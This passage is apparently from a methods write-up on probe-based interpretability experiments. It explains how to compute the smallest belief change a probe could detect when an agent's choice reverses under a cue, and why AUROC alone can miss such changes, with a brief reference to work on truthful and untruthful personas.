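The case for drive activation usually rests on a null result, in which the agent's choice reverses but the probe's readout of the world state doesn't change. An insensitive probe could give the same result even if the belief had changed, so the experimenter has to show how large a change in belief the probe could have missed.

This needs two measurements. The first is the probe's sensitivity *k*, the change in its readout for each unit of change in belief. Evidence whose reliability the agent learned in training can provide it. If such evidence should lower the agent's belief from 0.8 to 0.4, and the readout falls by 0.1, then *k* is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The second is the noise *s*, the standard deviation of the change in readout between matched trials with and without the cue. With *n* matched pairs, the smallest change in belief that the experiment has an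 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is about

2.8 × s / (k × √n)

If *s* is 0.2 and there are 100 pairs, this comes to 0.22. The blue light only has to lower *p* from 0.8 to just under 0.6, a change of about 0.2, to make the agent go right. The experiment is therefore slightly too small for a null result to count as evidence against belief change. It would need about 126 pairs for that.

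The fall in *p* needed to reverse the choice, and so the number of pairs needed to detect it, depends heavily on how close the agent was to switching options. If *p* had started at 0.62, a fall of just over 0.02 would have reversed the choice, and detecting it would take about 12,500 pairs. Reversals between options that the agent values almost equally are very hard to interpret, even though they are easy to produce.

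The experimenter should also measure the probe's sensitivity, *k*, with the cue light on. If the light halves *k*, the smallest change detectable with 100 pairs doubles to 0.45, and an experimenter who measured *k* only with the light off would miss this.

Many of the experiments on truthful and untruthful personas report AUROC, which can miss a change in belief because it depends only on the order of the readouts. For example, the light might lower the agent's estimate from 0.9 to 0.5 in rooms with food and from 0.3 to 0.1 in rooms without it. The probe would still rank every room with food above every room without it, so its AUROC would be 1 with or without the light. But in rooms with food, the left door's value would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, below the 0.6 for water, and the agent would reverse its choice because its belief had changed. Mallen and colleagues found that truth was almost as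 easy to decode under Bob as under Alice, which doesn't rule out such a change. An experimenter needs the average readout in each kind of room as well as the ranking.

An average can also hide a change if the light raises the agent's estimate in some rooms and lowers it in others. The trials where the choice reversed matter most, so the experimenter should calculate the smallest detectable change for those trials separately.
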